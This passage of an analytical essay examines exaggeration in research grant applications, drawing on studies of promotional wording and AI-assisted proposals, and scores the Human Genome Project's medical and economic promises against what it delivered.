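The milestone deters inflation both because it comes sooner and because people are more likely to notice if the applicant misses it. In this example, either difference alone would be enough. With a 0.3 chance of getting caught after three years, the expected penalty would be $1.3 million. With a 0.8 chance after 15 years, it would be $1.9 million.

A vague promise is safer to inflate than a distant one, because nobody can say for certain that the applicant has broken it. For a promise like Clinton's revolution in medicine, the chance of getting caught is close to zero. The penalty may also be small. Joly criticizes the "hype cycle," a model popular in business in which every new technology goes through inflated hopes and then disappointment before it proves useful. People who accept this model see disappointment as natural, so they have little reason to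 hold anyone responsible for it.

The formula leaves out that only winners risk the penalty, since applicants who lose never have to deliver anything. If inflating raises an applicant's chance of winning from 10 to 20 percent, the expected penalty for the three-year milestone is a fifth of $3.5 million, or about $0.7 million, and inflating is worthwhile after all. So early milestones are a better deterrent for a large program that expects to win than for an applicant with little chance in a crowded competition.

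The formula also leaves out conscience and counts a grant as profit rather than money to do work. Probably few scientists have made this calculation. The formula is more useful as a guide for funders, who can set earlier deadlines, keep track of who misses them, and ask for results that outsiders can check.

### Why discounting every claim punishes honest applicants

A funder that suspects everyone of exaggerating can't correct for it by cutting every claimed benefit in half, because the ranking stays the same. Suppose an honest team has a project worth 10 units and claims 10, while a rival has a project worth 6 and claims 12. After the cut, the honest team gets credit for 5 and the rival for 6, so the rival wins, as it would have if the funder had believed them both.

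The honest team may now be worse off than before. If the funder rejects any project it values below 6, the team gets no funding even without a rival, although its project is worth well over that minimum. To get credit for 10 units, it would have to claim 20. A funder that discounts everyone equally therefore pushes honest teams to exaggerate, and their exaggeration then seems to justify the discount.

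The funder needs to discount each applicant's promises separately, based on the evidence for them and how the applicant's earlier forecasts turned out. Reviewers find such judgments difficult. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) examined 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. The average correlation between two human reviewers' scores was 0.24, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Members of the panels that met later agreed somewhat more, at 0.38. Reviewers may disagree because they value different things, so these figures don't prove that inflated claims fool them. But if two experts agree so little about a whole application, a funder can't count on either of them to notice an exaggerated promise in it.

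A small advantage matters most when many applications have nearly the same score. In *Hypercompetition, score compression and AI co-authorship*, Kamerlin (2026) examined the 2025 round of the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, in which 9.6 percent of eligible applicants succeeded. In 13 of the 16 panels, at least a fifth of the proposals scored 93 or more out of 100, and the typical cutoff was between 96 and 97. A postdoc in Kamerlin's own group scored 96.4 and did not make the reserve list. Kamerlin concludes that the scheme is effectively a lottery. When scores are this close, a bolder claim that adds half a point could decide the result.

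### The growth of promotional words

Researchers have tried to measure exaggeration by counting words. For *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (2022), Millar, Batalo and Budgell analyzed 901,717 abstracts of successful NIH applications from 1985 to 2020. They looked for adjectives whose frequency had changed between the first and last years. Two of them read examples of each adjective in context and judged whether the writers could have removed it, or used a more neutral one, without losing information. They classed 139 adjectives as promotional, including "novel," "critical," "transformative" and "unprecedented." Of these, 130 had become more common and nine less common.

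The average increase for the 130 words was 1,378 percent. This is an average of the separate increases for each word, so words that were rarely used in 1985 dominate it. "Sustainable" appeared once that year and rose by more than 25,000 percent. If one word goes from 1 use to 20 and another from 1,000 to 1,500, the average increase is 975 percent, but total uses rise by only about half.

Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) report in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* that promotional words in successful NIH applications rose from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words. The share of abstracts with at least one such word rose from 72 to 97 percent. Words that stress novelty roughly tripled, which fits Joly's view that promoters have to present their work as new. Some of the change is probably due to words losing force through frequent use. "Important" became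 less common while "critical" became more common, and in 2020 "critical" appeared in a quarter of all abstracts, too many for it to mean very much.

Millar and colleagues had only the abstracts of funded applications, so they could not tell whether promotional wording helped or whether unsuccessful applicants used just as much of it.

NIH may have encouraged the trend. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, searched 16,495 of the agency's calls for proposals for the same words and found that they became 41 percent more common between 1992 and 2020. For 55 of the words, the trend in the calls followed the trend in applications fairly closely, especially for buzzwords such as "impactful," "scalable" and "transformative." An applicant who reads that the agency wants transformative research will naturally describe their own work that way. But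 any two things that rise over the same period will tend to correlate, and the researchers did not check whether particular applications echoed the calls they answered. Some of the words are also not promotional when they appear in a call, where "successful" may just describe an applicant who has won.

The habit seems to carry over into published papers. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2023) examined almost 2.4 million journal abstracts from NIH-funded research and found that 133 of the 139 words had become more common, similar to the trend in the applications studied earlier.

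Papers are still more restrained than the proposals that won their funding. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research*, matched 400 grants from China and the United States with one resulting paper each. They had an AI model score every text from 1 to 10 for grand claims about national needs and social benefits, and checked a fifth of the pairs against human ratings. Papers scored much lower than grants. In both countries, AI grants made more of these claims than cancer immunology grants. Wang and Sun chose each grant's most cited paper, so their study doesn't cover projects that produced little. Their result suggests that scientists make grand claims to funders and mostly drop them when writing for one another.

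### Do promotional words win grants?

To answer this, researchers need failed applications as well as successful ones. Peng and colleagues obtained 16,730 full applications of both kinds. Of these, 13,520 went to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. The rest came from one American university and went to NIH or the National Science Foundation (NSF). They counted the same 139 words and allowed for differences in the applicants' publications, past grants, age and gender, and in the applications' length, style and field.

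At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the estimated chance of funding rose from 11 percent for applications with the fewest promotional words to 21 percent for those with the most. The claim that promotional language can double an applicant's chances comes from comparing these two extremes. Most applications are near the middle, with about one promotional word in every hundred. Their estimated chance was roughly 15 percent, compared with roughly 20 percent for applications with two in every hundred. The results for the American agencies were similar but less certain.

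Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, which examined 11,535 biomedical applications. At both the Novo Nordisk Foundation and NIH, the odds of funding were about 1.5 times as high with one more promotional word per hundred. The two studies share several researchers and cover the same Danish funder and years, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

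Before these adjustments, promotional words made up 0.93 percent of the successful NIH applications and 0.89 percent of the unsuccessful ones, a difference of three or four words in an application of average length. So few words probably did not decide many grants. More likely, they tend to accompany something else that reviewers noticed, such as confidence, polish or a better idea. The applicants' earlier achievements explained much more of the outcome than their wording did.

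Qiu and colleagues also found that applicants who asked for the most money used a higher share of promotional words (1.1 percent) than those who asked for the least (0.9 percent). The incentive described above would produce this pattern, since exaggeration is more profitable when the grant is larger. But expensive projects may simply be more ambitious and deserve stronger words.

Peng and colleagues defend promotional language on similar grounds. They rated a Novo Nordisk application as more innovative if it cited unusual combinations of earlier work. Applications with more promotional words scored higher on this measure, and the successful ones later led to papers in more frequently cited journals. In Kellogg Insight's *Unique. Revolutionary. Fundamental. A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* (2024), Brian Uzzi, who worked on both studies, concludes that scientists use such language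 "in a judicious way." He answers "I would say yes" when asked whether they should deliberately use more of it.

This reply is serious enough that people should hesitate to call every "novel" or "unique" an exaggeration. The advice is harder to defend. If promotional words are informative now, it is because people with more innovative projects use more of them. Once everyone follows the advice, the words will no longer distinguish one project from another, and applicants will need stronger ones. Peng and colleagues also found that an application's innovativeness did not itself predict whether it won funding. Promotional wording may have helped unusual ideas past cautious reviewers, but the result isn't evidence that reviewers recognized and rewarded innovation.

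Peng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms and had software, not human reviewers, rate how positive the text sounded. When they replaced every such word, the rating fell for about nine in ten of the NIH and NSF applications. That is to be expected, since promotional words sound positive almost by definition, and the experiment did not test whether a scientist would have given the neutral version a lower score.

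These studies all count words, and wording is a weak guide to false promises. A team that calls its method "powerful," "robust" and "accurate" uses three words on the list and may be right about all three. Clinton's statement that genome science would revolutionize the treatment of most or all diseases contains none of the 139 listed words, because "revolutionize" is a verb. Finding an overpromise requires comparing the claim with the evidence available at the time, which nobody has done for hundreds of thousands of applications.

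In *Academics admit having to embellish possible impact of research to get grants*, Chubb and Watermeyer report that researchers in Britain and Australia felt they had to exaggerate the future benefits of their work when applying for funds. They call this "a natural survival instinct" in a very competitive system. This testimony is about the promises themselves, so it is more relevant than any count of adjectives, but it does not show how common the practice is or how far the claims departed from the truth.

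### Proposals written with AI

Since late 2022, applicants have been able to get fluent, confident text from AI in seconds, and many have. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words and phrases that AI models tend to overuse in 221,425 abstracts of successful grants. After the release of ChatGPT, they became 27 percent more common at NIH, 52 percent at NSF and 54 percent at UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder. They have recently become less common at NSF and the British agency. Researchers there may be using AI less, or newer models may write less recognizably, but Naser's data cannot separate the two.

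AI assistance may also help applicants win funding. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined about 5,700 confidential applications from two American universities, including unsuccessful ones. They estimated how much of each abstract AI had written or revised, and compared applications by the same researcher. At NIH, high AI involvement was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher than low involvement, but they found no such link at NSF. The NIH result is a correlation, and researchers may use AI more often for safer projects that would have done well anyway. It is probably separate from the promotional-language result, since leaving promotional words out of the analysis hardly changed the estimates of AI involvement.

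At both agencies, applications with more AI involvement were also more like the work that the same agency had funded the year before. Qian and colleagues checked whether AI had merely made the prose more uniform by having a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewritten versions were about as distinctive as the originals, which suggests that the ideas themselves were more conventional in the newer applications. In Joly's terms, AI use seems so far to be associated with proposals that gain credibility by resembling past successes, rather than with more radical claims to novelty. None of this research has tested whether applicants who use AI promise more than others.

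AI may also increase the number of competitors. The European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, 60 percent more than the year before. It expects to fund about 4.8 percent of them, down from 8.8 percent, so very few applicants will ever have to answer for what they promised. But AI is only one of several causes of the increase, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60% as Projected Success Rate Falls* (2026). The council had also opened the competition to anyone up to ten years past a PhD, whereas applicants previously had to be two to seven years past it. Applications for its Advanced Grants, which are for established researchers, rose by only 3.9 percent in 2026, after a much larger rise the year before, according to the ERC (2026). If AI were the main cause, those applications would probably have risen more.

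Easily generated text also makes a well-written promise less informative. Kamerlin asked Google's Gemini 3 to draft the part of a fellowship application that explains what the applicant and the host laboratory would learn from each other. A short prompt produced a specific and convincing draft for a fictitious applicant. Reviewers could once assume that someone had spent at least a few hours thinking about such a passage.

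In July 2025 NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. The rule concerns authorship and does not address promises that go beyond the evidence, which researchers were making long before they had AI to help them write applications.

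## What the Human Genome Project delivered

The Human Genome Project met nearly all of its technical goals, several of them early. Its medical results fell well short of what was promised in the first ten years, especially for common diseases, and came somewhat closer over 25 years. The best-known claim about its economic return, that each dollar brought back $140, comes from a calculation that did not measure a return.

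### Technical goals and the five-year plans

The project kept to its schedule partly because its leaders worked from a series of published plans, each covering about five years, with targets that outsiders could check. *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999) describes the results up to that point. An international group published the genetic map, the set of inherited landmarks used to find disease genes, a year early and with four to six times the detail that the 1990 goals called for. The physical map, made of DNA fragments arranged in order, also met its goal. Before 1996, most of the sequencing targets were for simpler organisms such as yeast and roundworms. In 1998, with the early mapping goals met and better technology available, the planners moved the deadline for the human sequence from 2005 to 2003.

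The project missed some of the tighter dates its leaders set later. Collins expected a working draft by the spring of 2000, and it came a few days into the summer. In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian expected the sequence to be finished by 2002, but the centers finished it in April 2003. These delays were small, and anyone who had read the plans could notice them.

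In 2022, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium closed the gaps left in 2003, adding nearly 200 million bases. It used machines that could read much longer stretches of DNA than the earlier ones. The project's definition of "finished" had allowed for these gaps, so they don't make the 2003 announcement false.

The price of sequencing fell much faster than the project's leaders expected. In February 2001 Collins told an audience at Harvard that the centers had been sequencing a thousand bases a second at full speed, and that 20 years earlier a thousand bases "was about enough to get a Ph.D.," according to Harvard Magazine (2001). He later estimated that the cost fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, which means the price halved roughly every nine months. Around 2000 he had predicted a $1,000 genome by 2030. The sequencing company Illumina said it had reached that price in 2014, and in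 2020 a competitor, MGI, announced a machine that would let some users sequence a genome for $100, according to the trade magazine GEN.

The project deserves only part of the credit for this. Its centers used an improved version of the method Frederick Sanger developed in the 1970s, and most of the later savings came from new machines that read huge numbers of fragments at once. Private companies built those machines, although NHGRI had set up grant programs after 2003 to bring the price of sequencing a genome down to $100,000 and then $1,000. The project also produced a reference sequence, which makes the short fragments from these machines far easier to put in order.

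### Scoring Collins's medical predictions

Clinton gave no dates for the medical promises he made in June 2000, and Collins later called this wise. Collins gave dates for many of his own predictions, so those can be checked.

Francis Collins gave his most detailed prediction in a 1999 lecture, which described a hypothetical patient in 2010. John is a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol whose father died at 48. He takes 15 genetic tests for preventable illnesses, which show that he has 2.5 times the usual risk of coronary artery disease, four times the risk of colon cancer and six times the risk of lung cancer. His doctor prescribes drugs chosen to suit his genes, which bring his heart risk down to normal, and the lung cancer result persuades him to stop smoking.

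Collins put a more cautious list on a slide in 2000 and reproduced it ten years later. At a news conference in June 2000, he also said that genetic diagnosis would take ten years and that treatments would start to appear perhaps five years after that. A "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" might come in another 15 or 20 years (Wade, 2010, *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*). Collins's article with McKusick and Jegalian, adapted from one he and McKusick published in 2001, added predictions for 2020.

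In the table, "partly met" means that a prediction came true by its date for some of the patients or conditions it covered.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests guide prevention and drug choice for a patient like John | 1999 | 2010 | Missed |
| Predictive tests for a dozen conditions | 2000 | 2010 | Met |
| Ways to reduce the risk for several of them | 2000 | 2010 | Met |
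| Many primary-care providers begin to practice genetic medicine | 2000 | 2010 | Missed |
| Genetic testing of embryos widely available, and its limits debated | 2000 | 2010 | Met |
| U.S. ban on genetic discrimination | 2000 | 2010 | Met |
| Unequal access to genetic medicine | 2000 | 2010 | Met |
| Gene therapy works for a few conditions | about 2000 | 2010 | Missed |
| Complete transformation in therapeutic medicine | 2000 | 2015–2020 | Missed |
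| Researchers begin to find genes for some of the most common illnesses | 2001 | 2006–2008 | Met |
| Tests reveal a person's susceptibility to many common conditions | 2001 | 2010 | Missed |
| Genetic tests of drug response are standard for many drugs | 2001 | 2020 | Partly met |
| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness | 2001 | 2020 | Missed |
| Every tumor gets a molecular profile and treatment to match | 2001 | 2020 | Partly met |

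Some of these results are open to argument. Congress banned genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment in 2008, but not in life insurance. Collins's phrase about primary care is so vague that a few enthusiastic doctors might satisfy it. But in 2021 Laura Hercher, director of research in human genetics at Sarah Lawrence College, told GEN that doctors were still uncomfortable interpreting genetic results. Some surgeons had apparently removed both breasts from women whose gene variants had no known link to cancer. New diabetes drugs that imitate the hormone GLP-1 could count as gene-based, since scientists discovered GLP-1 by studying a gene, but they did so in the early 1980s, before the project began.

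The successful predictions are mostly modest, and one of them, unequal access, is not a benefit. Most of the failed ones concern better treatment or the prediction of common illness. This may explain why reviewers of Collins's record reached opposite conclusions. GEN judged his predictions "fairly accurate overall," though several of the experts it consulted ran companies in the field. Joyner and Paneth (2019), in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, concluded that the predictions in the 1999 lecture had failed.

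John was an illustration, so it would be unfair to treat every detail of his case as a forecast. But Collins was telling doctors what their work would be like in 11 years. According to WORLD's *Humbled science*, he told Congress in 2003 that gene-based drugs for diabetes, Alzheimer's and hypertension were likely by 2020, and that the diagnosis and treatment of mental illness "will be transformed." The evidence in 2003 did not support such a firm claim about mental illness, so it was an overpromise by the test used for Clinton's speech.

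### The verdicts of 2010

On the tenth anniversary of the working draft, many people asked what had become of the promises. In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) wrote that everything on his slide had come true, "with some caveats," but he did not revisit the 1999 lecture. He also wrote that the consequences for clinical medicine had "thus far been modest" and that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Both statements are defensible because the slide had promised so little.

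Collins told reporters that many early predictions had been prematurely hyped, according to Reuters' *Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting* (2010), but he still expected most of the revolution to come "in the next 10 to 20 years" (HealthDay, 2010). In his own article he appealed to what he called the First Law of Technology, that people overestimate a new technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. The law may often hold, but anyone whose prediction has failed can cite it, and it gives no way to tell a prediction that will come true late from one that is wrong.

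Craig Venter stood beside President Clinton and talked about bringing cancer deaths to zero. Ten years later, when *Der Spiegel* asked him whether the project had brought very little medical benefit, he replied, "Close to zero to put it precisely," as quoted in Medicinsk Museion's *Venter's dismissal of the medical implications of genomics*. He saw no use in telling a patient about a risk that was 1 or 3 percent higher.

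Wade wrote in the *New York Times* that the search for the genetic causes of common illnesses was "almost back to square one." His best evidence was a study led by Nina Paynter of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Her team collected 101 variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease and checked them against the records of 19,000 women followed for 12 years. The variants did not help predict who would fall ill, and asking about family history worked better. The study was very nearly a test of what John's doctor was supposed to do in 2010. *The efficacy of predicting gene prediction* (2010), a critical blog post, pointed out that the doctor already knew from John's family history that he was at risk.

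Others thought these verdicts too harsh. Scientific American correctly noted that neither Clinton nor the researchers had promised magical cures by 2010, although Collins's lecture had described gene-guided prevention in ordinary practice by then. Mike Stratton, who helped lead a British project on cancer genomes, told The Independent that the sequence had "transformed our perception of cancer." Evans (2010), in *The Human Genome Project at 10 Years*, gave practical examples from his work as a clinical geneticist. Doctors could prescribe the HIV drug abacavir more precisely because they knew how a patient's genes affected the response to it, and they were getting much better at diagnosing rare genetic diseases. Evans thought the project well worth its cost but blamed scientists for overselling its short-term benefits.

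### Why common diseases were harder than expected

Collins hoped geneticists would find genes with effects as large as those in John's imaginary test results, where two genes put his risk of coronary artery disease at 2.5 times the average. In 2001 Collins and his co-authors expected that five to ten genes, perhaps more, would affect diabetes. Researchers have since linked type 2 diabetes to several hundred places in the genome, nearly all with small effects.

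The Wellcome Trust study of 2007 gave the first clear picture of this. It compared about 2,000 patients with each of seven diseases with 3,000 healthy people. Its designers assumed that common diseases came mostly from a fairly small number of common variants, so they looked for variants carried on at least 5 percent of DNA copies. *Optimizing the Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies* reports that a study of that size could reliably detect a variant that multiplied the odds of disease by 1.5 or more, but missed many weaker ones. The researchers warned that the 24 places in the genome they had linked to disease offered "limited potential" for clinically useful prediction, as Sturdy recounts. *Science* still named genome-wide association its breakthrough of the year because the method had worked.

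A genetic variant can have a real effect on disease risk that is too small to be useful to a patient. Suppose 10 percent of people get a certain disease, and one copy of a variant multiplies the odds by 1.2. A person with that copy has a risk of just under 12 percent, which would hardly change a doctor's advice. If the effects of several such variants multiply, a person would need about five more risk copies than the average person to have 2.5 times the odds, and about ten more to have six times the odds.

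By 2010 the variants known from these studies explained only a small part of the inherited risk. Some geneticists suspected that many of the links between variants and disease were statistical illusions. Wade thought it more likely that rare variants, which the early studies could not detect, caused most cases of common disease. Collins also expected whole-genome sequencing to find rare variants with larger effects.

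The British UK10K project tested this idea. Between 2010 and 2013 its researchers analyzed the DNA of about 10,000 people, 4,000 of them from two long-running population studies and the rest from studies of particular diseases, according to *Managing clinically significant findings in research*. In 2015, after examining a wide range of traits, they reported no evidence of uncommon variants with large effects. They concluded that studies of a few thousand people would find few such "quick wins," according to Sturdy. Much larger studies have since found some such variants, but too few to fulfil the original hope.

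Collins and his critics were both partly wrong in 2010. Other researchers confirmed most of the Wellcome Trust results in separate groups of people, which showed that those links were real. But the inherited risk of common disease is spread over a great many variants, most of which are common and have small effects.

Researchers also lacked evidence about what to do with a test result. In response to Collins's lecture, the Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention called his scenario optimistic, because little was being invested in the studies needed to supply its data. Even with a perfect list of risk genes, John's doctor would not have known which drug worked best for someone with his genes.

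### What arrived later

Patients with rare diseases have probably gained the most. A doctor who suspects a genetic illness but can't tell which one can now have the patient's whole genome sequenced and search it for a fault. In a British pilot study published in 2021, Smedley and colleagues sequenced members of 2,183 families and diagnosed 25 percent of the patients. Many of the families had spent years looking for an answer. About a quarter of the diagnoses immediately changed medical decisions for the patient or a relative. Most of the others didn't lead to a treatment, but they ended a long search, which families may still value a great deal.

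Cancer medicine has changed too, though the most famous examples depended little on the finished sequence. In 2010 Collins cited trastuzumab for breast cancer and imatinib for a form of leukemia as inspiring successes of targeted treatment. But regulators had approved trastuzumab in 1998, and imatinib was already producing dramatic results in early trials when the working draft came out. Chemists had designed imatinib to block a protein that scientists had studied since the 1980s.

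Vemurafenib, a drug for melanoma, is a better example. In 2002 the British cancer genome project that Stratton helped lead compared tumor DNA with the new reference sequence and found that many melanomas had a fault in a gene called BRAF. American regulators approved vemurafenib, which blocks the faulty protein, in 2011. Renato Dulbecco had proposed a similar use for the sequence in 1986.

By 2020 oncologists routinely tested only some kinds of tumor for such faults. Jesse Salk, an oncologist who also runs a sequencing company, told GEN that Collins's prediction was more accurate than Collins probably realized, but that the shortage of drugs would limit treatment even when doctors understood a tumor's genetics. In the same article, Mary Relling of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital said that testing patients' genes before prescribing drugs remained "relatively rare."

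Genetics also seems to help companies choose which drugs to develop. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) compared drug programs with and without human genetic evidence linking the drug's target to the disease. Programs with such evidence were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to approval. If 5 percent of unsupported programs succeeded, about 13 percent of supported ones would. The advantage hardly depended on the size of the genetic effect. A variant that barely changes anyone's risk can therefore identify a protein worth targeting with a drug, which is a better argument for genome-wide association studies than any test they have produced. But the study was observational, and targets with genetic support may also be better understood in other ways. The advantage was also largest for genes that cause single-gene diseases,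 and scientists had found many of those genes by studying families.

Research on a gene called PCSK9 led to new drugs, but doctors use them differently than in John's story. In 2003 French researchers found mutations in the gene in families with very high cholesterol. American researchers then discovered that people born with inactive copies had low cholesterol and unusually little heart disease. Drugs that block the protein the gene makes reached patients in 2015. A patient like John might benefit from one, but his doctor would prescribe it because of his cholesterol level, without needing to test his genes.

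Researchers still try to predict common illness using polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many variants. These scores have improved since Paynter's study. *Association between a Genetic Risk Score Based on Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* reported that in one trial, statins lowered the risk of heart disease by 44 percent in people with a high genetic risk, as measured by a 57-variant score, and by 24 percent in everyone else. If that result holds up, such scores might show who benefits most from statins. But Smith, Ware and colleagues (2015), in *Current Applications of Genetic Risk Scores to Cardiovascular Outcomes and Subclinical Phenotypes*, found that in many populations the scores added little to ordinary risk factors such as blood pressure and cholesterol.

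Hingorani and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion after examining 926 scores for 310 diseases. When they set the cutoff so that a score wrongly flagged 5 percent of the people who would stay healthy, the typical score caught only 11 percent of those who would become ill. A score with no predictive value would catch 5 percent. In 2025 Sturdy wrote that, in the dominant view, such scores still had low medical value.

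Scores may be more useful for deciding whom to screen. BARCODE1, a British study published in 2025, calculated prostate cancer scores for 6,393 men and offered scans and biopsies to those in the top tenth of genetic risk. Of the 468 who accepted, 187 had cancer. In 103 of these men, the cancer was serious enough that it would probably need treatment, and the usual blood test and scan would have missed 74 of those 103 cases. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether finding these cancers saved lives, which matters because many men have prostate cancer that never harms them.

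### The $140 return

In his State of the Union address in February 2013, Barack Obama argued for more research spending by saying that every dollar invested in mapping the human genome had "returned $140 to our economy." The figure came from a 2011 report by the Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organization. Life Technologies, a company that made sequencing machines, had paid for the report through its foundation.

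Battelle's analysts started with the $3.8 billion that the federal government spent on the project between 1988 and 2003, or $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars. They then estimated how much business American genomics companies and research programs did from 1988 to 2010, and used a standard economic model to add their suppliers' sales and their employees' spending in shops and on housing. The total was $796 billion, or a little over $140 for each of the 5.6 billion dollars spent.

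Economists objected that this measures activity rather than benefit. Suppose investors put $100 million into a genomics company, which spends it all on salaries and equipment, finds no drug and closes. The investors have lost $100 million, but by Battelle's method the company has added that much to the economy, plus whatever its staff and suppliers went on to spend. *The great DNA letdown* (Duncan, 2010) describes how real companies, including Celera and Human Genome Sciences, raised billions of dollars around 2000 by promising new drugs and large revenues. By 2010, several had stopped assuming they could profit from selling genetic information, according to Nature's *The human genome at ten*.

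The calculation also assumes that none of this would have happened without the project. Most of the scientists and technicians in the industry would have found other work, and some companies would have sequenced DNA anyway. The ratio divides all the output by the government's early spending, leaving out private investment and later public grants. When Battelle updated the study in 2013 and counted $14.5 billion in federal genomics spending up to 2012, the ratio fell to about 65, even though the total output had grown.

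None of this shows the project was a bad investment. A true estimate of the return would compare people's health and the cost of research with what they would have been without the project, and nobody has produced a convincing estimate. Backers in the 1980s promised more modestly that the project would help keep the United States ahead in biotechnology. American companies later led the market for sequencing machines, which fits that promise, though they might have done so without the project.

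### Ten years, 25 years and how much credit to give

In reply to Wade's article, Leon Rosenberg of Princeton and Huntington Willard of Duke wrote that scientific discoveries usually take 25 years or more to improve health care, citing antibiotics and organ transplants among other examples. If they were right, 2010 was too early to judge the project, but it is reasonable to judge it now.

The project's medical results have improved unevenly since 2010. By that year they included a few cancer drugs, some tests of drug response and faster discovery of rare-disease genes. Since then, doctors have begun to use whole-genome sequencing to diagnose rare diseases, more targeted cancer drugs have reached patients, and companies have learned to use genetics to choose drug targets. The prediction of common disease has improved much less, and nothing so far resembles a revolution in the treatment of "most,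 if not all" diseases. Collins made his predictions for 2010 and 2020, so those that missed their dates were wrong even if they come true later.

The project's effects also become harder to isolate over time. Vemurafenib depended on the reference sequence, but also on tumor samples, years of chemistry and clinical trials that other people paid for. Emmert-Streib and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking at whole populations. They plotted life expectancy and cancer deaths in the United States, Australia, Germany and Finland, and saw no change in the long-term trends after the project ended. This is good evidence against a rapid revolution, but it doesn't show that the project did nothing, because a treatment for a rare disease would not show up in national life expectancy, and nobody knows what the trends would have been without the project.

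Scientists would almost certainly have sequenced the human genome eventually even if Congress had refused to pay. Celera had its own draft in 2000, though it used the public data. The public project's distinct contribution was probably to make the sequence available sooner and for free. In 1996 its scientists agreed to release their data freely, and the project adopted a policy of posting it within 24 hours. Collins thought this greatly benefited later research.

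The economist Heidi Williams tested a version of this claim in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). For a couple of years, until the public project sequenced them too, some genes were available only from Celera, which charged companies for access and restricted how the data could be used. Williams compared these genes with genes that were public from the start. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and the development of genetic tests by roughly 20 to 30 percent, and the gap persisted after the genes became public. Her result covers only one part of what the project did, but unlike Battelle's figure, it is an estimate of a difference the public project made.

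## What happened to the promises that were missed

Genomics continued to receive funding after Collins's predictions for 2010 failed. The British government announced its most ambitious genomics program for patients only two years later. A promise like this can survive its failure because by then people have built institutions around it and can restate it in several ways. Some of the people who restate it are being honest, since researchers do learn from disappointing results and change their plans, but it can be hard for outsiders to tell this from making excuses.

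### How a promise becomes a requirement

In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) studied how promises affected a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. He mainly argues that promises turn into requirements, through a process called the promise-requirement cycle. Researchers begin by describing, often vaguely, what a technology could do. If funders and colleagues accept the description, they put it on the agenda and start to expect it. They provide money and protect the work from critics while it is still unproven. The researchers then work out more exactly what the technology has to do, and their results give them material for the next promise.

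One example is UK Biobank, a collection of DNA and health records from half a million volunteers. Geneticists had hoped since the 1980s to find the genes behind common diseases. By 1999 British funders were discussing a national collection, because the search would need very many people. UK Biobank recruited its first volunteers in 2005, two years before the Wellcome Trust study gave convincing evidence that such searches could work. By then, people with staff, budgets and recruitment targets were obliged to pursue that hope.

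The cycle can be useful because each round pushes researchers to be more specific, which may narrow the gap between what they promise and what they can do. This happened with the Human Genome Project's technical goals, which its leaders revised every few years. But the cycle also makes a program hard to stop, because the funders and ministers who accepted the promise have their own reasons to want it to succeed.

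Pesch (2019) observes in *Democracy versus innovation* that when a promised technology fails, its promoters usually blame a shortage of resources. They say there was too little money or too much legislation, or that society was not ready. Any of these explanations may be true, but each leads naturally to a request for more support and leaves the promoters' own credibility unexamined.

Sturdy (2017), in *Personalised Medicine and the Economy of Biotechnological Promise*, notes that society will overlook a broken promise as long as science seems beneficial overall. This tolerance is mostly sensible, since a funder that punished every failure would soon receive only timid proposals. But it also means that a success in one field can lead people to overlook a broken promise in another.

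*A Sociology of Expectations*, by Brown and Michael, points out that failed expectations have sometimes severely damaged the reputation of whole professions and industries. Within about ten years, several genomics companies had dropped their plans to sell genetic information, but public programs, which have no investors to satisfy, can usually take longer.

### Four ways to restate a promise

A program that has missed a promise can postpone the date, as Collins did in 2010 when he put most of the genomic revolution 10 to 20 years in the future. A later date is reasonable if whoever sets it can explain what caused the delay and why the new date is better founded than the old one. Otherwise it invites a joke that Williams (2015) borrows from American soccer in *Perspectives on what is needed to implement genomic medicine*: genomic medicine is the medicine of the future and always will be. Williams,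 who works in the field, uses the joke to express the critics' view, but he thinks they underrate the field's progress.

Another way is to narrow the beneficiaries, so that a promise to most patients becomes a promise to the smaller group for whom the method works. This may be the most honest response, provided the program also tells the other patients that it has dropped them.

A program can also change the benefit it promises. After genome-wide association studies found mostly small effects, Sturdy reports, their advocates began to present them as a way to "better understand the biology of disease," though they still hoped that better prevention or treatment would follow. A program can hardly miss that goal, because even a disappointing result adds to understanding.

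Finally, a program's supporters can call the next tool the missing step. For genomics in the 2000s, that tool was bioinformatics. Janet Thornton, who directed the European Bioinformatics Institute, said it would "allow translations from knowledge and research into medical practice," all the way to family doctors, according to Salter and Salter. Others thought the missing step was larger samples or finer sequencing. *Evidence-Based Genetic Education of Non-Genetic-Expert Physicians*, a review of research in Amsterdam, reports that ten years after the working draft, people were also calling for better-educated doctors to bring about the revolution.

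All of these things really were missing, but a promoter who names one missing step at a time never has to say how many remain. Before paying for a new tool, funders could ask what result would show that it was not enough.

### When the means becomes the end

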